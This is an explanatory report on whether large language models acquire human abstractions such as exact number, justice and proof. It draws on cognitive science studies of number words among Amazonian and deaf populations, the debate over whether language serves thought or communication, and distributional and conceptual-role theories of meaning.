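# Whether language models hold the abstractions people reach through language, and whether they could go beyond them

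## Abstraction, concepts and how language models are trained

An abstraction is a representation that keeps what different cases share and leaves out how they differ, so it can apply to new cases. The concept of a dog is an abstraction from particular dogs. People form some abstractions without words, but they reach many others through language, such as exact number, justice and mathematical proof. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from text written by people, and they discuss these subjects fluently. Researchers disagree about whether such a system acquires the abstractions or only the patterns of words that express them. A further question is whether it could form abstractions that no person has expressed.

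The concept of exact number illustrates both questions. Children learn "seventeen" from hearing people count, quote prices and talk about birthdays, and end up with a concept that applies equally well to seventeen spoons and seventeen mistakes. People learn number words readily once the words exist, but few, if any, could have invented them unaided, as Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* They see a vocabulary as a store of thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers discovered. A language model encounters "seventeen" in many of the same sentences but never handles seventeen objects, so the first question is whether it acquires the concept. The second is whether it could go on to form new abstractions. Mathematicians have extended the concept of number to include zero, negative numbers and imaginary numbers, and a machine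 might find the next extension before a person does. Whether that would exceed human abstraction depends on which of several senses of "exceed" is meant.

### What abstraction is

The term "abstraction" has long been used loosely. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024) reports an effort to agree on a clearer meaning, in which 52 researchers from psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and neighbouring fields voted on definitions. All of them endorsed defining abstraction as forming general ideas by picking out what is similar or typical in what people experience, in what they hear and read, or in concepts they already have, though their average confidence in the definition was 82 out of 100. Under this definition, abstractions can come from language as well as experience, and can build on earlier abstractions. The definition describes a process,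 whereas "an abstraction" in this report means the product.

Abstraction discards information. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* cites an earlier survey of definitions, which found that they share the idea of "information reduction". Abstracting the number seventeen from seventeen spoons discards their material, shape and order, and keeps only the fact that they pair off one to one with any other collection of seventeen things, with none left over.

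The adjective "abstract" is more confusing because it has two opposites, "specific" and "concrete". In *Beyond concreteness*, Bolognesi (2025) explains that "animal" is more abstract than "fish" because it is less specific, while "beauty" is more abstract than "necklace" because it is less concrete, that is, harder to perceive through the senses. A concept can be abstract in one sense but not the other. For example, restorative justice is fairly specific but not concrete, and furniture is a general category of concrete objects. Bolognesi reports an Italian experiment in which people classified words as concrete or abstract. They were faster with specific words than with general ones and faster with concrete words than with abstract ones. The two effects did not interact, which is some evidence that the scales are psychologically distinct. Researchers have still conflated them. *On abstraction*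 (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) criticises an influential definition that ranks "friendly dog" as more abstract than "furry dog" on a single scale, which mixes how specific a thought is with how easily one can picture it.

Abstraction in the sense of dropping detail produces concrete concepts as well as abstract ones, so "dog" is an abstraction even though dogs are concrete. Abstraction also differs from generality. "Thing" is about as general as a word can be, but knowing that something is a thing supports almost no conclusions about it, because things have so little in common. A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further information would settle. Vagueness is separate from abstractness, since "heap" is concrete but vague and "seventeen" is abstract but precise.

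The glossary defines abstract concepts, in contemporary usage, as those that people understand primarily on the basis of language. Asifa Majid, a member of the group, disagreed, asking whether colour concepts would then be concrete for sighted people and abstract for blind people. The problem is greater for a system that learns only from text, because every concept it had would be abstract by this definition, even the concept of a banana. The older definition, by which a concept is abstract when the senses cannot detect what it stands for, avoids this problem.

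### Categories, relations and relations between relations

Abstractions also differ in what they keep. A category such as "dog" keeps many features that occur together, since dogs look, move and smell more or less alike. "Barrier" keeps only a relation. A fence, a tariff and a language can all be barriers because each can block something else. Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, define a relational category as one whose members share a relational structure but need not share any other properties. For example, a bridge has to connect two things, which may be river banks, generations or ideas. They cite an informal count in which about half of the hundred most frequent nouns in a large corpus of British English are relational.

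Relational concepts seem to be harder for people to use and learn. Gentner and Kurtz gave people four minutes to list examples of a category. People listed an average of 23.2 examples for categories such as animal and fruit, but only 14.2 for relational categories such as trap, barrier and filter. The same chapter describes an experiment in which Kloos and Sloutsky taught people categories from an artificial world. People learned the relational categories extremely poorly from examples alone, but when they were told the rule, they learned them better than the feature-based ones. If that result carries over to ordinary learning, explanation matters most for relational concepts, and text contains a lot of it.

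An analogy relates one relation to another. Gentner and Rattermann (1991) define analogy as similarity in relational structure, regardless of the objects involved. For example, bread is to a slice of bread as a lemon is to a slice of lemon. Bread and lemons have little in common, so one has to compare the two relations to see the analogy. Ratios work the same way: 3 is to 6 as 50 is to 100. Language helps by turning a whole relation into a noun, which can then enter into further relations. Gentner and Kurtz give the examples "damage prevention" and "reversal of fortune", and regard this use of nouns as a source of great expressive power.

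"Dog", "barrier" and "analogy" differ in how abstract they are, with many degrees between them. Gentner and Asmuth (2019), in *Metaphoric Extension, Relational Categories, and Abstraction*, argue that relational concepts emerge gradually from concrete ones, as repeated analogies bring out the structure that the cases share. The differences still matter for testing, because a system might sort dogs from cats without error but be very poor at recognizing barriers. Success with one kind of abstraction is therefore weak evidence about another.

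### Words, concepts and what it is to hold one

A word is an item of a language. A concept is the mental or computational representation that a thinker uses to sort things of some kind and reason about them. Words and concepts do not match one to one. Reilly and colleagues mention nine-month-old infants who discover that a toy wails when tipped and then try tipping similar new toys, which shows that they have a usable concept without a word for it. One word can also express different concepts, as "side" does when it refers to the surface of a box or a position in an argument. Dutch and Mandarin have separate everyday verbs for cutting with scissors and cutting with a knife, while English speakers use "cut" for both. Fluent use of a word therefore does not prove that the speaker has the concept that other people express with it.

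The glossary calls concepts relatively stable units of knowledge that let people extend what they know without learning each new instance, and 98% of the group agreed with this definition. Marina Bedny objected that it understates how concepts are embedded in theories. She notes that even young children know that dogs, unlike chairs, eat, grow and come from other dogs.

Concepts, as this report uses the term, are one kind of representation. Engineers often call any internal pattern that correlates with a feature of the input a representation, but philosophers usually require more. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) set out two conditions on which theories have converged. The internal state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does next. A representation must also be capable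 of being wrong. Suppose that flies, and occasionally a bee, set off a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state simply meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. On many theories, a state's function determines what it represents, so this state represents flies, even when a bee sets it off, because evolution selected it for dealing with flies. In a language model, training would have to do the selecting.

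Holding the abstraction "seventeen" could mean having the right structure, so that seventeen comes after sixteen, is odd, is prime, and is the sum of ten and seven. It could also mean connecting the number to the world, by telling seventeen spoons from eighteen, or using it where nobody has shown how, such as in counting the pauses in a speech. A pocket calculator has much of the structure but no connection to spoons. In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls doing the right thing in a new situation the core of understanding. Others emphasize the connection to the world. People who disagree about whether a model has the concept of number may have different requirements in mind, so it helps to ask which ones they mean.

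### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information to each token's vector from the other tokens it can draw on, weighted by relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model has to link "it" to "class". The numbers the network computes as it processes an input are called its activations.

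Training starts from prediction. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. After the words "To be or not to", the loss is about 0.1 if the network gave "be" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave "be" only 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this on more text. This is pretraining, and it often uses trillions of words of web pages, books, articles and computer code. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

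Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it further on examples of requests with good responses. They then use people's rankings of its answers to make it favour answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without comparing it to anything a person wrote, for example by checking the result of a calculation or running a program. A verifier can reward a method that appears nowhere in the training text, if the model tries it and it works.

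Developers now train the leading models on images as well as text, and often on sound and video. The question of what models can learn from text remains, partly because abstractions such as justice or proof by contradiction cannot be photographed, so language is still the main source for them. Even for things that can be photographed, such as dogs, adding pictures would not settle whether a model represents them. Millière and Buckner report an argument, which Millière developed with Dimitri Coelho Mollo, that training on several kinds of data is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. The argument holds that representation depends on whether training has selected internal states for carrying information about the world, and that post-training for factual accuracy might do this even in a model trained only on text. It relies on the selection-based theory of representation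 described above, so a reader who rejects that theory need not accept the argument.

### From the training objective to what a model can do

Millière and Buckner argue that we can't conclude that a language model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or have concepts, just because it learned by predicting them. They call this common inference the redescription fallacy, a name they had already used in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). People who make it overlook post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting the next piece of human text. They also confuse the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, makes a similar case by comparing training to natural selection. Selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but bats do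 more than reproduce. They also hunt by echo, because doing so helped their ancestors to reproduce.

A language model might complete "She had forty-one sheep and sold twenty-four, which left her with" with "seventeen" because that sentence, or one very like it, was in its training data. It might also get the answer by subtracting. Both are next-token prediction, so describing the model's output that way doesn't show which process produced it.

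Exposing the fallacy removes one quick argument against the possibility that models subtract, but it does not show that they do, let alone that they hold the concept of number. Millière and Buckner still accept that the training data and objective plausibly constrain what a model can learn, and that mathematical proofs show limits on what some network designs can compute. A sceptic can make a better case by arguing that models succeed on problems close to their training data and fail on unfamiliar ones. Experiments on trained models can test this claim.

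The simplest experiments change the problem, for instance by using quantities that are unlikely to have appeared together in any text. Others look inside the network. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature in the network's activations, which tests whether the information is there. They then alter the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, which tests whether the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. They cite a study by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations directly impaired its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The model had been relying on a distinction that it learned by predicting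 text, without anyone programming it in.

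## Which human abstractions depend on language

Unlike the distinction between singular and plural, exact number, justice and proof are not part of language itself, and people might have reached them in some other way. Text probably contains much of what a learner needs if people acquire an abstraction mainly from what others say and write, but text may contain little more than mentions of it if they acquire it by handling objects or living among other people.

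Three claims about language and abstraction are easy to confuse. The first is that language expresses abstractions, which nobody disputes. The second is that language helps people acquire them, so someone who never learned the words would reach the abstraction late or not at all. The third is that language is part of using them, so someone who lost the words would lose the abstraction too. A person could need language to acquire an abstraction but not to use it.

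### Vocabulary as a collective product

Lupyan and colleagues defend the claim about acquisition. They argue that a vocabulary is a product of collective intelligence, not just a set of labels for divisions that already exist in nature, and that people can combine the abstractions they learn from it into new ideas. They conclude that human intelligence owes more to language and the rest of culture than to the power of individual minds.

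Lupyan and Zettersten (2021), in *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, argue against the rival view that children already have the categories and only learn which word goes with each. They call this view "cognitive priority." If it were right, people who lack a word should usually have the concept anyway.

Even critics of Lupyan's position accept that communities shape their vocabularies to suit their needs. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews research on words for relatives. A language with separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother gives its speakers more to learn but lets them be more precise. Existing languages balance the two efficiently, so their kinship terms usually can't be made much simpler without losing information. Words for colours and seasons show the same pattern.

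Inventing number words is possible but hard. Most languages of the Pano family in Amazonia traditionally had established number words only for one and two. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025) describes how speakers, under growing economic pressure, have coined expressions for larger quantities and borrowed Spanish numerals extensively. The coined expressions are often long, and they don't belong to a shared system.

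### Exact number without number words

Number is the best-studied test of whether people have an abstraction without the words for it. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) reports tests of seven Pirahã, with most of the data from four men. Gordon laid out objects such as batteries or nuts, and they tried to put down the same number of batteries. They were fairly accurate with two or three objects and less accurate with more. When copying a simple row, they were right about 75% of the time even for the longest rows, but on harder versions their accuracy fell to zero for the larger sets.

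The Pirahã's average answer was almost exactly right, but the spread of their answers grew in proportion to the number shown, with a standard deviation of about 15% of that number. College students' estimates show about the same spread. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã could estimate large quantities but not represent them exactly, and he presented this as a rare case of language determining what people can think.

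In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) ran similar tests with 14 Pirahã adults, using spools of thread and balloons. Participants got 54 of 56 trials right when they could see the spools and match them one to one, but only 24 of 56 when the experimenter hid the spools. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants did worse on the simple matching task because his batteries moved about on an uneven surface. They also found that the word Gordon had translated as "one" does not mean one. Speakers used it for a single spool when the experimenter was adding spools, but for as many as six when he was taking them away.

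The near-perfect matching suggests that people don't need number words to understand that one object more or less makes a difference. Frank and colleagues argue that number words are a technology for remembering exact quantities and carrying them across time and space. But the Pirahã could solve the simple task by putting one balloon next to each spool, which doesn't require representing how many spools there were or having a concept such as seventeen. Frank and colleagues accept this, and say that their experiments do not show that the Pirahã represent the exact size of large sets.

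The Pirahã also have little need to count in daily life, so their culture might explain the results just as well as their language does. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011, *Number without a language model*) separated the two by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua. These adults could not hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language, so they communicated with hearing people through their own gestures, called homesigns. They had paying jobs and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more. For comparison, the researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

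When the homesigners held up fingers to report how many things were on a card, they were always right up to three, but right only 44% of the time for larger sets. One held up nine fingers for a pen of ten sheep. They could estimate about as well as the unschooled hearing group. When they saw the card for only a second or two, too briefly to count, they were right on 31% of the larger sets, compared with 34% for the hearing group. But in six tasks that gave participants time to count and asked them to match a number of disks or knocks, the homesigners were right on 33% of the sets larger than three, compared with 91% for the hearing group and 94% for the signers.

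The homesigners still understood that a set has an exact number, though they had no reliable way to find it. The experimenter put some objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then either changed the number of objects or left it the same. Homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number stayed the same and never when it changed. After a change, they usually adjusted their answer in the right direction.

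Four people is a small sample, but the difference from the comparison groups was large, and neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains it. Living among people who count is evidently not enough. It is less clear which part of language the homesigners were missing. Spaepen and colleagues suggest a memorised list of number words, but also mention other features of language. They add that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might serve the same purpose.

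In a later study within one culture, *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom know many more number words than others. They estimated the point at which each person switched from exact matching to approximation, and found that it did not go beyond the highest number the person could count to. Schooling alone would not explain why each person's limit followed their own count list, even though people with more schooling might do better at any number task.

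Children seem to learn number words before the concepts, rather than learning the words only as far as they already have the concepts. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, another study of the Tsimane', found that children could almost always recite the list of number words further than they could use it to hand over the right number of objects.

There is also evidence against a strict dependence on number words. The same article describes earlier research on Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for high exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, apparently by using spatial strategies where the Melbourne children relied on language. The tasks did not require language, so the result shows that people can sometimes get the right number without it. Researchers can also underestimate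 a language's number vocabulary. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) documents twenty number expressions in Awetý, which earlier accounts had credited with only five or ten.

Number words may also help people who already have the concept of number. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) found that English speakers match quantities much as the Pirahã do when experimenters stop them from counting. The English speakers still had the concept of number, but they couldn't use their usual way of keeping track of a particular number.

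### Relations, false beliefs and named categories

Words might also matter for relational concepts, because objects that share a relation often don't look alike. Fedorenko and colleagues describe research, summarised by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, in which children or other primates learned a word or symbol for a concept such as "same" and then succeeded on some relational reasoning tasks. In other experiments, calling a bigger object "daddy" and a smaller one "baby" drew children's attention to relative size. A child looking for the "baby" in each of two groups has a reason to compare sizes and ignore colour and shape. Lupyan and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gentner and others in which deaf children without a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning.

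Adults can benefit from relational words too. *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude*, a study of people who speak both English and the Australian language Pitjantjatjara, reports that having special words for comparison, like "bigger", makes it easier to compare magnitudes. These studies show that words help people notice and use relations, but not that the words are necessary for noticing them.

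The evidence on false beliefs bears more directly on acquisition. Understanding false belief means understanding that people act on what they think is true, even when it isn't. For example, someone will look for her keys where she left them even if they have since been moved. People can't see beliefs, but they talk about them constantly. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adult homesigners, who had spent their lives watching other people interact. They concluded that, without language, watching is not enough to develop an understanding of false belief.

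They contrast the homesigners with the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf pupils began to create at a special education centre in Managua in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Those pupils also had no existing sign language to learn, but they could sign with each other. Homesigners use their gestures only with hearing people, who never use them among themselves. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a shared language, but not completely, because the first signers encountered that language at school or in vocational training.

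Grammar may also help children reason about beliefs. Some researchers argue that children get better at this when they learn sentences such as "Sam thinks that the shop is open." Such a sentence can be true even if the part after "that" is false, which gives a child a way to represent a mistaken belief.

Lupyan and colleagues also rely on experiments with ordinary categories. Given the same experience of the objects, people learn a category more easily if it has a name. Zettersten and Lupyan found in 2020 that they also do so if its parts are easy to name. Interfering with people's use of language makes them worse at learning rules and at attending to a single feature, such as colour. Fedorenko and colleagues object that researchers cannot always trace such effects to the brain's language system, and cite a brain-imaging study in which sorting objects into categories did not engage it. Even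 if language causes these effects, making a category easier to learn is a much weaker effect than making it possible to learn.

### The case that language serves communication

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that people use language mainly for communication and that they think by other means. Their main argument is that if some kind of thinking relied on language, the brain's language areas would be active during it, and people who lost their language could no longer do it. They find that neither is true of any kind of thinking researchers have tested.

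The language areas form a network in the left hemisphere that responds to speech, writing and signing, both when people understand language and when they produce it. The network is sensitive to word meanings as well as sentence structure, so if thinking used words or grammar, one would expect the network to be active during thought. Yet brain scans show that it is mostly inactive while people do mathematics, reason logically, read computer code or work out what someone else believes, and that other networks are active instead. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, 2025), a set of symposium papers, Anna Ivanova describes brain regions that are next to the language areas but separate from them, and that respond to tasks about meaning whether the material is words or pictures.

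Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but can still do arithmetic, plan, reason about causes, find their way around and judge what other people believe. In one study, patients with severe grammatical difficulties did as well as healthy people on a variety of number tasks. In another, a patient with aphasia did as well as healthy people on tests of false belief. People with aphasia can also judge what is happening in a picture, even though the language areas of healthy people respond somewhat to such pictures. So activity in the language areas during a task does not show that the task requires language.

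Fedorenko and colleagues add that infants and many animals, including crows, elephants and octopuses, solve problems without language. Deaf children who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build detailed knowledge of the world, although some of their reasoning develops late. Good language also does not guarantee good reasoning, since people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language.

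This is strong evidence that adults can use many abstractions without language. Fedorenko and colleagues still think language transformed human life by letting each generation pass on what it had learned. They also accept that missing out on language harms children's thinking, because it is such an important source of information. Lupyan and colleagues say something similar about acquisition.

### Separate brain areas and separate development

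Lupyan and colleagues reply that two abilities can use different parts of the brain even though one helped to form the other. They suggest that as people become expert in a language, the processing of its sounds and grammar becomes specialised and separates from other abilities. They compare this with vision, which language affects even though it is not a linguistic process. In one experiment, hearing a word helped people to see an object they would otherwise have missed. Someone who learned chess from a book doesn't need to read to spot a good move, but she may still have got the idea from the book.

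The same reasoning limits what aphasia can show. Most people with aphasia had decades of language before their brain damage. If a woman learned arithmetic at six and can still do it after a stroke at sixty impairs her language, then her arithmetic doesn't depend on the language abilities she lost. But she may have needed language to learn it.

Lupyan and colleagues also point out that aphasia impairs some reasoning, citing studies in which people with aphasia had trouble with non-verbal reasoning problems and with recognising that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But these deficits are hard to interpret, because the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning and a stroke can damage both. Patients who lose language but keep an ability are more informative, since they show that the ability can survive without language. Fedorenko and colleagues have the stronger argument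 about the use of abstractions.

They have less evidence about acquisition. They note that the language areas are already separate from those for reasoning in young children, but the children in the relevant studies were about four and had been hearing language for years. They list as an open question how the brain changes between six months and three years, when children begin to connect words with meanings, because precise brain imaging is difficult at that age.

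The evidence from deaf people who grew up without language is more relevant, and both sides appeal to it. It shows that people can think abstractly without language, but they may not arrive at a particular abstraction without it. The Nicaraguan homesigners could reason about money and understood that sets have exact sizes, but they did not develop a system for finding those sizes.

The two sides are closer on exact number than their papers' titles suggest. Gibson and Piantadosi wrote the case for communication with Fedorenko, but they also wrote the Tsimane' study with Pitt, which concludes that language makes large exact number concepts possible. The positions are compatible if people need to learn a system of symbols to acquire those concepts but can then use them without the language areas. Fedorenko and colleagues observe that the symbols needn't be words, since "9" can represent the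 same number as "nine". The main remaining disagreement is over how many other abstractions are like exact number.

### Sorting the abstractions

The evidence suggests that some abstractions depend on language more than others. Exact numbers above three or four seem to require number words or other learned symbols. Sameness, relative size and spatial relations are easier to grasp with words. The role of language in understanding false beliefs is less clear. Language seems important, and perhaps necessary, for developing this understanding, but people with aphasia can retain it, and the studies of people without language are small. Estimating quantities doesn't require language, since infants and several other species can do it.

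None of these experiments tested justice or mathematical proof. Both probably belong with exact number, because people learn them largely through explanation and argument, but that is a guess. The last column of the table lists what a learner might get from text alone, if text does for the learner what language does for people.

| Role of language for people | Abstractions | What text could pass on |
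|---|---|---|
| Seems necessary, unless other symbols take its place | Exact numbers above three or four | Most of it, since people express these numbers in words and numerals |
| Helps people acquire or use them | "Same"; relative size; spatial relations; false belief; categories based on a single feature | A good deal, though people also learn these from objects and from each other |
| Not needed | Approximate quantity; exact quantity up to about three; the idea that one more object changes a set | Descriptions of them, but not the experience from which people and animals usually learn them |

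## The argument that predicting text teaches concepts

Even if text contains most of what a learner needs in order to acquire exact number or justice, a language model might not extract it. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Some researchers argue that learning to do this well enough also teaches it concepts. Their argument has four premises:

1. People's concepts shape the text they write.
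2. To predict varied text well enough, a system has to recover the structure that produced it.
3. That structure includes conceptual roles, the patterns of inference and association that link each concept to others.
4. To have a representation with the right conceptual role is to have the concept.

If all four are true, a system that predicts varied text well enough has concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make most of this case in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, but they claim only that models have probably captured some important aspects of human meaning. Lupyan and colleagues similarly argue that a powerful enough learner, given enough language, will reconstruct many of the conceptual and causal structures behind human thought.

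### What a word's neighbours reveal

People's concepts almost certainly shape what they write. Someone who writes "seventeen guests" has usually counted the guests. But habit, politeness and advertising shape text too, and writers leave out what they expect readers to know. The linguist Zellig Harris pointed out in *Distributional Structure* (1954) that people can also have ideas they can't readily express in their language. Text may therefore record some concepts in detail and others hardly at all.

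Harris still thought that a word's distribution, which he defined as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs, could reveal a good deal about its meaning. He observed that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their distributions usually differ, which linguists now call the distributional hypothesis. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except for a few that contrast the two terms. "Lawyer" occurs in some of those sentences too, but rarely in ones about eye examinations. A linguist can compare "oculist" and "lawyer" without asking anyone what they mean, by removing "oculist" from some sentences, asking people to fill the gaps with any words they like, and counting how often they choose "lawyer".

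Textbooks usually credit the idea to both Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth. Brunila and LaViolette argue in *What company do words keep?* that the two men had quite different theories of meaning, only one of which covered more than the relations between linguistic forms. A system trained only on text has to rely on those relations.

A small invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a researcher counts how often three words appear near "plus", "equals" and "rain" in a collection of text:

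| | Near "plus" | Near "equals" | Near "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| three | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| wet | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For counts like these, the cosine is 1 if two words occur in the three contexts in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no context in common.

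cos(two, three) = (8×7 + 6×7 + 1×1) / (√101 × √99) ≈ 0.99

cos(two, wet) = (8×0 + 6×1 + 1×9) / (√101 × √82) ≈ 0.16

So a program with no other information about numbers or weather can group "two" with "three" and keep both apart from "wet". But it has learned very little about the number two. The counts ignore word order, so "three minus two" and "two minus three" look the same. The vectors don't indicate that three is larger than two, or that two and three make five. The counts also don't depend on whether the text is true, so a text that always said two plus two equals five would produce the same counts for "two" as one that got the sum right. A cosine of 0.99 seems too high, since we have both words to tell two from three.

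Harris thought that form corresponds to content much more closely in connected discourse than in single words, above all in proofs in mathematics and logic. Each line of a proof has to follow from earlier ones, so the order of the lines carries information about inference.

### From counting neighbours to predicting text

A language model has to take word order into account, because "three minus two equals" and "two minus three equals" need different continuations. But Lupyan and colleagues note that a system can learn from simple frequencies that "morning" often follows "Good". They expect it to need a richer model of the world to predict text well across topics as varied as recipes, feelings and scientific findings.

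Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes them. They also cite a mathematical result from 1980 showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one dimension over time. Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

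These examples show that a learner can sometimes infer causes it has never observed, but not that accurate prediction requires doing so. Astronomers predicted the position of the moon for many centuries by combining circular motions, without any concept of gravity. Their predictions were good enough for most of their purposes, so the argument depends heavily on how accurate a model's predictions have to be.

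In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of every possible exchange, an example Millière and Buckner discuss. Such a machine would predict well without recovering any structure, so good prediction doesn't logically require recovering structure. Real models don't have enough memory to work this way. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, which is a hundred million times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model. A model that can add such numbers must have some procedure that covers many cases at once, but that procedure might be a collection of separate shortcuts.

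Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that evidence from grammar shows a system trained on strings of words can represent more than strings of words. Critics of language models sometimes assume that it can't, a mistake close to the redescription fallacy. The evidence concerns how models learn to form questions. "The man will win" becomes "Will the man win?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. But for "The man who can swim will win", moving the first auxiliary produces nonsense. Futrell and Mahowald report that earlier networks trained to form questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

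Ahuja and colleagues also trained models on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. According to Millière and Buckner, the models could still make verbs agree with subjects many words away. So the models had learned more than which words occur side by side.

This is good evidence that training on text can lead a model to recover hidden structure, but that structure is grammar. Every sentence gives some evidence about grammar, while only some give evidence about justice. Futrell and Mahowald also accept that models can analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. The premise is more plausible if it claims only that predicting varied text makes a model likely to recover much of the structure behind it. Researchers would then have to test each model to find out which concepts, if any, it had recovered.

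### Concepts as roles

The rest of the argument relies on conceptual role semantics, a theory of what gives thoughts and words their meaning. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines the conceptual role of an expression as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other expressions to connect perception with action. Suppose someone uses a mental symbol for "if … then" in the thought "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". When she learns that Felix is a cat, she tends to conclude that he is an animal, and when she learns that he is not an animal, that he is not a cat. On this theory, the symbol means "if … then" because of its role in inferences like these.

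Only some of a symbol's effects belong to its role. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes everything about them that affects people's dinners but not their occasional effect of amusing penguins.

Piantadosi and Hill think this theory explains cases that are hard to explain on the view that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" is meaningful, but nobody can point to justice. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, because such a machine is impossible. Yet people who understand the phrase can reason that the machine would need no fuel, and that they shouldn't invest in a company that promises to build one.

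Piantadosi and Hill illustrate the theory with postage stamps. A country could make its stamps out of glass, and intelligent ants might use scents. They argue that these would still be stamps because people or ants would pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. They also mention the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without strictly defining any of them. Most people who use it know little about what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass are not meaningless.

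If this is right, text is a promising source of concepts, because writers use concepts as well as name them. For example, people write that it is unjust to punish an innocent person, even to deter others, and that unequal pay for the same work needs a justification. A model that predicts how such arguments continue has to be sensitive to which claims support which others. Piantadosi and Hill describe the evidence that models learn conceptual roles as promising but partial.

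They also think that having a concept is a matter of degree. People had a concept of water before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched the concept by linking it to hydrogen and oxygen. A model's concept could similarly be thinner than a person's. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

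### Holism, association and the senses

One objection to conceptual role semantics is that it makes concepts too hard to share. Block imagines that one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not. If every inference is part of the concept's role, the two have different concepts of a tiger, and it is unclear how they could disagree about whether tigers are dangerous. Philosophers call this problem holism, because a change in any part of the network of inferences could change the meaning of every concept in it.

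If we respond by counting only the inferences that define a word, Block pointed out, "cat" and "dog" would have the same role, because this excludes the kind of information that distinguishes them. He preferred to ask how similar two people's meanings are along several dimensions, rather than whether they are exactly the same. This fits the idea that models have concepts to some degree, but there may then be no definite answer to whether the role "justice" has in a model is the right one. Block also had no method for measuring the similarity, and he described his version of the theory as more of a framework than a theory.

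A more serious objection for language models is that association differs from inference. "Salt" strongly suggests "pepper", but a fact about salt implies nothing about pepper. "Felix is a cat" implies "Felix is an animal", but writers seldom put the two sentences together because the conclusion is too obvious to state. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether the correlations that a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them.

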